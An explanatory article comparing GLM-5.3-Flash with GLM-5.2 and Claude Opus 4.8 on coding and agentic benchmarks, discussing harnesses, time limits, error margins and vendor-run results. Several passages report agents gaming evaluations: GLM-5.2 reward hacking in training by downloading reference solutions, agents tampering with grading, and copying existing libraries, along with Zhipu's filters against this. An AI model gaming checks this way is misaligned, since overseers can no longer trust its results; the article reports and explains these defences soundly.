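# GLM-5.3-Flash against GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8: coding and agentic benchmark results

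## The three models and how coding agents are tested

The Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released the language model GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August 2026. On its release page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Zhipu claimed that the model beats the company's larger GLM-5.2 on six coding and agentic benchmarks and comes close to Claude Opus 4.8, from the American company Anthropic. An agentic benchmark tests a model on tasks that take many steps and require tools, such as a terminal, files or business software.

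GLM-5.3-Flash is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Opus 4.8 is closed, and customers can use it only through Anthropic or the cloud companies that host it. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, ranked Opus 4.8 first overall when it came out in May. If Zhipu's claim holds, a model that is free to download nearly caught up with Opus 4.8 within three months.

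### The models

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Anthropic | Zhipu | Zhipu |
| Released | 28 May 2026 | 16 June 2026 (weights) | 26 August 2026 |
| Total parameters | undisclosed | 744 billion | 320 billion |
| Active parameters | undisclosed | 40 billion | 18 billion |
| Longest input | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Access | Anthropic and licensed clouds | download, MIT licence | download, MIT licence |

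Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and is now a listed company, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Its model sizes come from its own pages, including the code repository *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. Some sites list the same GLM-5.2 model at 753 billion parameters instead of 744 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI hardware, explains that the higher figure counts every number in the downloadable file.

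GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash are separate models. GLM-5.3 is a full-size model built on the same base as GLM-5.2, and it was already out by 18 August. Ox Alpha is the name Zhipu used to offer GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously on two developer platforms before its release, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In both GLM models, most parameters sit in parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) through only a few of them. In Flash, each token passes through 8 of 288 experts plus one that all tokens share, according to the hosting company Featherless. The parameters used to process a single token are called active. Flash has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion, or just under 6%, are active, and the proportion in GLM-5.2 is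 about the same. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic depends mostly on the active number, so Flash needs a little less than half as much of each as GLM-5.2.

A second difficulty with long tasks is the computation and memory they require. An agent that runs commands and reads their output for hours accumulates a very long transcript. At each step, the model relates the current token to earlier ones, an operation called attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the transcript's length, and a transcript twice as long takes four times the computation. The model also stores a record of each past token in memory, called the KV cache.

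Flash combines two ways of reducing this work. In sparse attention, which GLM-5.2 already uses, a small indexer scores the earlier tokens and the model attends only to the ones that look relevant. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports that this reduced the work on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for the first model in the series. In linear attention, the model keeps a running summary instead of attending to earlier tokens individually. It updates the summary with each new token, so the work grows only in proportion to the text's length, but the summary loses detail. When the GLM-5 Team converted half the layers of a small 9-billion-parameter model to one kind of linear attention, the model's score on RULER, a test of finding things in long texts, fell from 75.3 to 64.0 at 128,000 tokens.

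Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* counts 34 linear layers and 11 sparse layers in Flash. The linear layers track nearby context, and the sparse layers retrieve exact details from much earlier. Zhipu reports that, averaged per layer, Flash needs 3.0 times less attention computation than GLM-5.3 and has a KV cache 4.4 times smaller. These ratios should also hold against GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture as GLM-5.3. Flash also has fewer layers (45, compared with 80 in GLM-5), so the saving over the whole model is probably larger. These savings explain how Zhipu could offer a long-running agent at a low price, but they don't directly show whether Flash solves more tasks.

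### One terminal task, step by step

Terminal-Bench, for example, is a widely used benchmark of command-line work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. The container is a Linux environment that is isolated from the machine it runs on and holds the files the task needs.

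Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a task to build a Linux kernel from source code. The model produces only text, so it cannot act on the container directly. A second program, the harness, connects the two. It first sends the model the instruction, a description of the available tools and, in recent versions of the benchmark, the time limit.

The model answers with a command, such as one that lists the files. The harness types the command into the terminal, captures the screen output and sends it back. The model reads the result and issues the next command. For example, it may open a configuration file, start the compiler, find that a library is missing, install it and start the compiler again. The details of the harness matter in this process. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives the model one tool for typing and another for reading the screen,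 and the typing tool does not wait for a command to finish. A blank screen may therefore mean that the kernel is still compiling. If the model takes it for a failure and starts over, it loses time it may need later.

The tests run after the loop ends, which happens when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit. They check the state of the machine, regardless of what the model wrote about its own success. Anthropic compares this to testing a booking agent by checking whether a reservation exists in the database. From version 3.0 on, Terminal-Bench copies the finished files into a second container and runs the tests there, which makes it much harder for an agent to tamper with its own grading. Each attempt either passes or fails, so a kernel that compiles but fails one check scores zero.

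The tests can be faulty. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, such as instructions or checks that did not properly specify the work. Their repairs became version 2.1. Scores for the 19 agents they compared rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking hardly changed. Scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 are therefore not directly comparable.

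### Four settings that move a score

A harness determines which tools the model has, how its instructions are worded and what happens when the transcript grows too long. Its effect can be larger than the gap between two generations of models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the research group Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a larger difference for the open-weight model Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the same bugs in one harness and 34.9% in another.

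On the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard for version 2.1, Anthropic's models do best in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% there and 74.6% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's neutral harness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored eight points lower in Google's tool than in Terminus 2. Epoch AI recommends using one standard harness to compare models and the leading commercial tools to find out how well a model can do at its best. Both approaches are reasonable, but a table that mixes their results is hard to interpret.

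The effort level controls how much a model reasons before and between its actions. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 spends more tokens at higher levels to get better results. Its default is "high", the third of five levels. Both GLM models default to "max", their top level, and Zhipu recommends in its repository keeping GLM-5.2 there for leaderboard runs. A tester who keeps the defaults therefore compares Opus at its middle setting with Flash at its highest. Setting every model to "max" is fairer, but companies define "max" differently, and one model may use several times as many tokens as another at that setting.

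Time limits lower the scores of slow models and of models run on slow servers, because an attempt that runs out of time fails even if it was nearly finished. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team set the limit at eight hours for every task, and leading models then rarely ran out of time. Faster processors and more memory also help, because work such as compiling a kernel takes less time.

A token limit caps how much a model can write in one response, including its reasoning. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it never issues its next command. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes failed this way on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Anthropic's Opus 5, and the testers had not enabled the option for longer outputs. Open-weight models carry an additional risk because many companies host them, and the hosts differ. Epoch AI found that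 some hosts cut responses off below their advertised limit, and that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new release, noticeably worse than older models.

A few lines are enough to give readers the test details they need. For its Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lists the harness and its version (Claude Code 2.1.211), five hours per attempt, 65,536 output tokens and three attempts per task. Many published scores come with less detail than this.

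### Pass rates, error and Elo ratings

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. Testers who can afford it run every task several times and average. With N tasks, m attempts at each and cᵢ successes on task i,

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ/m).

The repeats matter because the same model in the same harness behaves differently from run to run. Bjarnason and his co-authors ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on all 500 bugs. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. A lead of two or three points from one run per model is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

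The number of tasks sets another limit. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a hypothetical model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from 50% to 70%. If a rival solves 65 of another 100 tasks of the same kind, the standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points, so the five-point lead could easily be chance. The comparison is usually more precise when both models attempt the same 100 tasks, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. Running each task five times is less informative than running 500 different tasks, because it averages out the luck of single attempts but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark includes.

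Some work has no clean pass or fail. For a slide deck or a market analysis, testers show a judge (often another model) two submissions without naming their makers and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they compute Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The rating formula gives a model an expected win rate of 50% against an equally rated opponent and 91% against one rated 400 points lower. On GDPval-AA, a test built from office tasks in 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis rated Opus 4.8 at 1,890 on its release, 121 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. The 1,890 can't be interpreted by itself because it depends on which other models are in the pool and where the testers fixed the scale. A high win rate also doesn't guarantee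 good work, since the judge may have preferred the less bad of two poor reports.

### Who ran the test

A vendor-run result is one that the model's maker measured and published. The maker knows which settings suit its model and chooses which benchmarks to announce, so these results can make the model look better than it is, even if the maker is honest. They can also be more accurate than outside results, because outsiders sometimes get the set-up wrong. For example, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on the customer-service test tau-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the generic one that many testers use.

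An independent result comes from a tester that makes none of the models being compared. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* requires the same conditions for every model, with the output limit set to the maximum each maker allows. Independent testing prevents makers from choosing which results to show, but testers can still have ties to them. Anthropic and Zhipu, along with OpenAI and others, help pay for the leaderboard runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, although the benchmark's own team does the testing.

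## June to mid-August 2026: the scores that stood before the release

When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, it published a table comparing the model with Opus 4.8 and six others. The scores below come from its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8* (2026). GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 range from nearly tied to almost 21 points apart.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Who tested GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
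| FrontierSWE | open-ended projects lasting hours | 74.4 | 75.1 | Proximal |
| PostTrainBench | improving small language models | 34.3 | 37.2 | the benchmark's team |
| SWE-Marathon | compilers, whole services | 13.0 | 26.0 | Abundant AI |
| SWE-bench Pro | changes to existing software | 62.1 | 69.2 | Zhipu |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Terminus 2) | command-line work | 81.0 | 85.0 | Zhipu |
| DeepSWE | changes to existing software | 46.2 | 58.0 | Zhipu |
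| NL2Repo | a whole code repository from a description | 48.9 | 69.7 | Zhipu |
| MCP-Atlas | use of external tools | 76.8 | 77.8 | Zhipu |

The 74.4 on FrontierSWE is a "dominance score", which doesn't measure the share of projects a model finished. Zhipu dates the score 16 June, which suggests that it changes as other models join the ranking. If so, the 0.7-point difference means that the two models did about equally well against the same competitors.

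On PostTrainBench, an agent must improve small language models by training them further on one H100 graphics processor. Published scores for Opus 4.8 differ. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives 34.1%, which would put GLM-5.2 narrowly ahead. Zhipu's card gives 37.2%, and its launch post ranks GLM-5.2 second to Opus 4.8. The article also lists Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model missing from Zhipu's table, so it may use a later version of the leaderboard. For June, 37.2% is the better figure, because Zhipu had good reason to announce a first place if it had one.

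Outside testers ran GLM-5.2 on all three benchmarks of very long tasks, but Zhipu chose to publicise the results. The most lopsided result in the table is from one of these benchmarks, SWE-Marathon, where GLM-5.2 scored half as much as Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Zhipu ran SWE-bench Pro itself with a tailored instruction prompt, and GLM-5.2 still finished seven points behind Opus 4.8.

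The Terminal-Bench 2.1 row is harder to trust. Zhipu also published a row for each model's best reported harness, where the order reverses, with 82.7 for GLM-5.2 and 78.9 for Opus 4.8. The 78.9 matches the benchmark team's result for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and is 6.1 points below the 85.0 that Zhipu lists for the same model in Terminus 2. Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 four hours per task in Terminus 2 and no time limit in Claude Code. A four-point difference in either direction means little under these conditions.

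DeepSWE offers a cleaner comparison because its makers ran both models themselves, at maximum effort and in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. They wrote its 113 tasks from scratch instead of adapting old code changes, so the solutions could not have been in any model's training data. The 20 June leaderboard (DeepSWE, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 44% and Opus 4.8 at 59%, each with a margin of two points. GLM-5.2 was much cheaper, at $3.92 per task compared with $13.22. Zhipu's June table reported similar scores of 46.2 and 58.0, but the near ties on other benchmarks got more attention.

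### Terminal-Bench 3.0

In July the Terminal-Bench team replaced the benchmark's 89 tasks with 74 new ones, previously called Frontier-Bench, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. In Claude Code, GLM-5.2 solved 5.1% of the new tasks (about 3.8) and Opus 4.8 solved 21.1% (about 15.6).

The new tasks take longer and cover more kinds of work. Besides source code, an agent may have to deliver a database snapshot, a formal proof, a chip design or a musical score. Some tasks involve a GPU or a network of several containers. Agents may use the internet but are told not to look up solutions. Before accepting a task, the team tested it with strong agents, the reference solution and agents that deliberately cheated.

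The change was made because version 2.1 had become so easy that it no longer clearly separated the best models. When two models can do most of a test, they both score close to the maximum, even if they differ widely on harder work. Terminal-Bench's example is Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0.

This can't be the whole explanation for GLM-5.2. Four other models (two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Grok 4.5 and Sonnet 5) scored 74.6% to 79.3% on version 2.1 and still solved 14% to 21% of version 3.0. GLM-5.2 had a higher reported score than any of them on version 2.1 but did far worse on version 3.0. Zhipu's generous time limits may have inflated the version 2.1 score, and GLM-5.2's training may also have suited the older kind of task. Version 2.1 was a repaired edition of a set that had been public since November 2025, so every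 developer had months to practise on similar problems. Version 3.0 came out after both models.

Other explanations fit less well. GLM-5.2 also used Claude Code when it scored 82.7 on version 2.1, so Anthropic's harness is unlikely to have lowered its score much. Chance is also unlikely, because the gap is 16 points and the standard error of the difference, with 74 tasks, is about 5.4 points. Version 3.0 did have faults. In version 4.0, the team fixed 19 tasks, removed 8 and reported fewer runs that ended in timeouts or errors. But Zhipu later published its own version 3.0 score for GLM-5.2, which was 4.6% with a listed limit of ten hours per task, so time pressure probably wasn't the main problem.

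### GLM-5.3 and its training

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Zhipu attributes the whole improvement to post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

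For this stage, Zhipu wanted tasks closer to an engineer's job. It placed the model in sandboxes that imitate developers' workstations, and some of the exercises took days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes one exercise. The model received a machine-learning engineer's working environment and had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, make it faster, and prove that the output had not got worse.

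Zhipu's developers could not build enough of these environments by hand, so the company had AI agents build them. The hosting company Baseten explains the procedure in Baseten's *GLM 5.3*. Research agents turn patterns from real work into runnable tasks, and a judge agent checks that each task has a solution. The system then generates a grader without showing it the reference solution, presumably so that the grader checks the result instead of looking for one particular answer. Zhipu uses the grader only if it

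- rewards the known correct solution,
- gives nothing to a run in which the agent did nothing, and
- gives nothing to a run that left the task unfinished.

If a bad grader rewards a shortcut, reinforcement learning trains the model to keep using it, a problem known as reward hacking. GLM-5.2 did this during training more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. In coding tasks, for instance, an agent can pass the tests by downloading the reference solution from GitHub. Zhipu then used a filter to flag suspicious tool calls and a second language model to judge them. When a call turned out to be a shortcut, the system blocked it and returned dummy data so the training run could continue.

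A grader could pass all three checks and still be open to cheating, because none of them involves a clever fake. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu therefore also studied records of agents' attempts and closed the shortcuts it found. Outsiders can't easily tell how many remained.

On very long tasks, some attempts finish much later than others, so Zhipu trains on attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch. If an attempt exceeds the model's input limit, the system replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there.

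### What GLM-5.3 gained

Zhipu's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) compares the new model with both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 85.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 | 58.0 |
| NL2Repo | 48.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 |

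The sixfold rise on Terminal-Bench 3.0 is far too large to be chance, even with only 74 tasks. GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 on that test is less certain, at 7.2 points with a standard error of about 7. Zhipu also ran GLM-5.3 itself, with ten hours and up to 600 turns per attempt, whereas its 21.1 for Opus 4.8 matches the score that the Terminal-Bench team measured.

The DeepSWE gain has a similar weakness, because Zhipu raised the time limit from two hours in June to six in August. GLM-5.2's score is 46.2 in both tables, so Zhipu appears to have reused the June result instead of rerunning the model under the new limit. Some of the 20.7-point gain may therefore come from the extra time. Time alone probably doesn't account for most of it, since GLM-5.2 improved so little with long limits on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

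Early outside evidence also showed real progress. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, in tests run by Proximal, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

In *GLM-5.3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert considered whether Zhipu had merely tuned the model to the tests and concluded that the published scores were genuine. He also thought that Zhipu probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because they directly affect its share price, and that GLM-5.3 is likely a narrower model than the best American ones. He added that many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they lag. This can make a model better at real work while still improving it most on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. The gains were uneven,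 and GLM-5.3 remained almost 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo.

The result matters for GLM-5.3-Flash because it shows how much Zhipu could add without a larger model. But Flash can't have started from the same base, because its attention layers differ and, as Raschka notes, it has a built-in vision encoder, which GLM-5.2 lacks. Doubleword, which hosts the model, says on its page *GLM-5.3-Flash* that Flash was trained on 30 trillion tokens of text and other media.

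It is less clear whether Flash was then trained in the same simulated workstations. The detailed accounts of that training date from GLM-5.3's launch and cover only that model, and Zhipu did not disclose the training data even for GLM-5.3. Reusing the environments would have been easy, since a task and its grader work with any model that can operate a terminal. Zhipu's training software also supports a method in which a smaller model writes an answer and stronger models grade it token by token, and GLM-5.3 could have been one of the graders. Both are plausible guesses, and GLM-5.3's scores can't be used in place of Flash's.

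### The Ox Alpha preview

The anonymous preview of Flash as Ox Alpha began on 20 August on the coding platform OpenCode and on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, it was free for a week and had a stated capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day.

Users soon linked the anonymous model Ox Alpha to Zhipu. They compared how Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 split text into tokens and found a match in 30 of 30 trials. They also came across an error code from Zhipu's interface, according to TinyFish's *221,000 developers sent their code to a model*. Some had suspected DeepSeek, another Chinese company, before Zhipu confirmed the model's identity with the release on 26 August.

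The count of 221,000 developers in TinyFish's title shows that many people were curious about Ox Alpha, but it is weak evidence of how capable the model was. Ox Alpha was free, so developers had no reason to ask whether it was worth its price or whether Opus 4.8 would have done the job better. The count also includes anyone who tried the model once and gave up. Token volume is an even worse guide, because an agent that fails and starts again uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first attempt.

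## 26 August 2026: Zhipu's coding results

Zhipu writes in *GLM-5.3-Flash* that the model "consistently outperforms GLM-5.2, often by a wide margin" on six coding and agentic benchmarks while "approaching Claude Opus 4.8 overall". According to a list of scores that a contributor posted on the *GLM-5.3-Flash* download page, only two of the six, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, are coding tests. The other four cover expert questions and professional work done with tools, and in Zhipu's figures Flash beats GLM-5.2 on all four. Zhipu also reported two coding results outside the six, on NL2Repo and its own Z.ai Code Bench.

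| Benchmark | Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 63.4 | 46.2 | 58.0 |
| NL2Repo | 56.3 | 48.9 | 69.7 |
| Z.ai Code Bench v1.0 | 29.0 | below 29.0 | 29.5 |

GLM-5.3-Flash's large gain over GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE is the best-supported result in this table. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gain shrinks to 1.6 points when both models use the same harness, and an outside tester found GLM-5.2 ahead. The gap between Flash and Opus 4.8 is wide on NL2Repo. Nobody outside Zhipu can check Code Bench.

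The GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scores in the first three rows are those Zhipu published in June. Only Flash's scores are new, and Zhipu measured them with different settings. *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF*, by the developer vcruz305, reprints Zhipu's notes listing those settings. The notes don't mention Terminal-Bench 3.0, FrontierSWE or SWE-Marathon, which are harder or longer tests, although Zhipu had used all three to promote GLM-5.3 earlier that month.

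### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench is an open-source project. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models independently, gives an example task. The agent gets a folder of Yelp reviews and must train a small text classifier on them. The classifier must be under 150 megabytes and reach at least 0.62 accuracy on reviews the agent never sees.

Zhipu's engineers had studied what correct solutions to these tasks need while working on repairs to the benchmark, though this doesn't show that Zhipu trained on the tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026), the announcement of version 2.1, credited that earlier work with contributing to 11 of the 28 fixes. One of the faulty tasks had asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL. The repairs also helped Zhipu's competitors, most of all Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in Claude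 Code.

Zhipu ran Flash in Claude Code, with six hours per task and up to 65,536 tokens per response. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 in Terminus 2 and 82.7 in Claude Code, so Flash's lead is 3.3 points over the first score but 1.6 when both models use Claude Code. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so a 1.6-point lead is about one and a half tasks. The standard error of each score is around 4 points, so these runs can't show which of the two models is better.

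Even the matched comparison isn't exact. GLM-5.2 ran without a time limit and, according to the notes in *GLM-5.2-FP8*, could write twice as much per response, which favours it. But Flash had a newer version of Claude Code.

The 85.0 for Opus 4.8 is harder to explain. In June Zhipu listed it under the Terminus 2 harness without naming a source. It is more than 10 points above the Terminal-Bench team's result with that harness. Anthropic published the team's lower figure in its system card, according to the software company Vellum. Zhipu's June figures were also higher than the team's for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (84 against 78.2) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (74 against 70.3).

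All the competitors' scores in that row are whole numbers, while Zhipu's own have a decimal. Zhipu may have copied the competitors' scores from a tester that rounds its results. Or it may have run those models itself with the four-hour limit it gave GLM-5.2, which would help explain why their scores are so high.

Whatever its source, the 85.0 score for Opus 4.8 works against Flash, putting it 0.7 points behind. Flash would be 5.4 points ahead of the Terminal-Bench team's score of 78.9 for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but that comparison would unfairly favor Flash because Zhipu replaced the benchmark's usual time limits with a six-hour limit.

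| Tester and harness | Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, Claude Code | 84.3 | 82.7 | – |
| Zhipu's June table, Terminus 2 | – | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Code | – | – | 78.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, Terminus 2 | – | – | 74.6 |
| Vals AI, Claude Code | – | – | 69.7 |
| Vals AI, Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |

Only Vals AI tested all three models in the same harness. Flash scored lowest, 4.9 points behind GLM-5.2 and 9 points behind Opus 4.8. Its score was also 21 points lower than in Zhipu's run.

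Setting a model up badly can produce such a low score, but Vals AI's other results make a general fault in its testing unlikely. Five models have Terminus 2 scores on both Vals AI's leaderboard and the Terminal-Bench team's: Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. The two scores for each model differ by less than 3 points. Vals AI's scores for Zhipu's models are lower than Zhipu's own by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 17 for GLM-5.3 and 21 for Flash. The most likely reason is that Zhipu's set-up was more generous, especially with time.

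Vals AI's runs took similar amounts of time per task, averaging 16 minutes for Flash, 14 for GLM-5.2 and 15.5 for Opus 4.8, so time doesn't obviously explain why Flash lost more than GLM-5.2. Flash may work less well in Terminus 2, a harness for which Zhipu published no Flash score. Terminus 2 expects each command in a fixed format and makes the model try again if it's wrong, so a model that often gets the format wrong loses time. The company that hosted Flash for the test could also have served it poorly.

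Flash scored 4.9 points below GLM-5.2 in Vals AI's runs, but this doesn't prove that it is worse at terminal work. With 89 tasks, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 7 points. Still, neither set of runs shows that Flash is clearly better.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE, a benchmark owned by the company Datacurve, tests whether an agent can make a substantial addition or repair to a working open-source project. One task is to add configuration files to Cliffy, a toolkit for building command-line programs. Another is to extend etree, a Go library, so that it can compare, patch and merge XML documents. The 113 tasks come from 91 projects in five programming languages. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an unofficial source, reports a median length of 273 words for the task descriptions and a median of 612 added lines of code for the reference solutions.

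The agent works without internet access and commits its changes (saves them to the project's version history). According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a script then extracts the commits, applies them to a clean copy of the project in a new container and runs tests that the agent has not seen. The tests check what the program does, so a solution's names and structure can differ from the reference solution's. Each attempt passes or fails as a whole.

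Version 1.1 added the clean container to guard against tampering. With the change, Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort rose only from 58% to 59%, according to the release notes (DeepSWE, 2026). Zhipu labels its column v1.1 but gives Opus 4.8 the older score of 58.0, which is about one point too low.

Datacurve's own scores are close to Zhipu's for all the models. The figures below for Flash and GLM-5.3 come from *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM-5.3 Flash on DeepSWE* (2026), an analysis of the benchmark's published attempt records by Together AI, which sells model hosting. The others come from the June leaderboards. All are at maximum effort.

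| Model | Zhipu's figure | Datacurve's figure | Datacurve's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 63.4 | 63.4 ± 4.1 | $0.24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 ± 2.7 | $3.99 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2 | 44 ± 2 | $3.92 |
| Opus 4.8 | 58.0 | 59 ± 2 | $13.22 |

The two figures for Flash match to the decimal. This could be a coincidence, but Zhipu may also have quoted Datacurve's result, or both figures may come from the same set of attempts. The match therefore doesn't independently confirm the score. GLM-5.2's two figures come from separate runs and are only about 2 points apart.

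Flash leads GLM-5.2 by 19 points in Datacurve's figures. The standard error of that difference is at most about 6.5 points, even if the two models had attempted different tasks, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhipu ran both models in mini-swe-agent with a 400,000-token transcript limit. It allowed Flash six hours per task, the same as GLM-5.3, and GLM-5.2 two hours, but the extra time probably made little difference. Together AI reports that Flash's attempts took 26 minutes on average, so few can have come near two hours. GLM-5.2 also took about as many steps per task as Flash (129 against 123).

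The lead over Opus 4.8 is much less certain. It is 4.4 points on Datacurve's figures, less than one standard error, and it depends on the effort level. Opus 4.8 solved 52% of the tasks in DeepSWE's June results at "high", its default effort level, which is 7 points lower than at maximum effort. With both models at their defaults, Flash would lead by about 11 points.

Contamination could favour Flash on this benchmark. The tasks have been on GitHub since at least June, and each one's files include a reference solution, which is hidden only from the agent during the test. Flash came out more than two months later, so the solutions could have been in its training data, even by accident. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did not have this advantage because Datacurve's tasks were newly written. There is no evidence that Flash was trained on the solutions, and GLM-5.2's successors improved on other tests as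 well.

A single score also doesn't show how reliable the model is. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve runs every task four times and counts attempts that exceed the time or transcript limit as failures. Flash passed 39 tasks every time and 17 never. It passed the other 57, half of the benchmark, on only some attempts, so it solved 85% of the tasks at least once. A user who can check the result and try again would therefore get much more out of Flash than the 63.4 suggests, and retries are cheap at 24 cents an attempt.

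Automatic checks are also needed to catch damage to code that already worked, which a developer who looked only at the new feature could miss. Together AI found that 6.9% of Flash's attempts broke a test that had passed before the agent touched the code, compared with 4.4% of GLM-5.3's.

### NL2Repo

NL2Repo, introduced in *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding et al., 2025), gives the agent an empty workspace and one document that describes the project and how other programs will call it. The agent must plan the structure, write all the modules and deliver software that installs and runs. The score is the percentage of tests passed in each project, averaged across projects, so partial work earns credit. Flash passed an average of 56.3% of the tests per project, which does not mean that it finished 56% of the projects.

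Flash scored 7.4 points higher than GLM-5.2 on NL2Repo, again with higher token limits. It could write 64,000 tokens per response and use a transcript of up to 1 million tokens, while GLM-5.2's limits were 48,000 and 400,000. The higher limits may matter more on NL2Repo than on DeepSWE, because an agent that writes a whole project has to keep track of every file it has created. Zhipu published no result for GLM-5.2 under the new limits, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the model itself.

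An agent can cheat by downloading an existing copy of the library it is supposed to write, just as agents could download answers during GLM-5.2's training. Zhipu checked both of its own models for this, but didn't specify in its notes whether the Opus 4.8 score comes from a run with the same check.

That score, 69.7, appears in both Zhipu's June table and the August table in *GLM-5.3*. Neither table gives a source or settings for it. Published scores for the same model can differ on this benchmark. Zhipu lists GPT-5.5 at 50.7, while *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists it at 45.1.

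Flash trails Opus 4.8 by 13.4 points, more than twice that discrepancy. The same paper reports 75.3 for Anthropic's later Opus 5, far above the 56.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a high score for an Anthropic model is not unusual on this test. Opus 4.8 is probably much better than Flash at building software from scratch, though the exact gap is uncertain. Flash's score is only about a third of the way from GLM-5.2's to Opus 4.8's.

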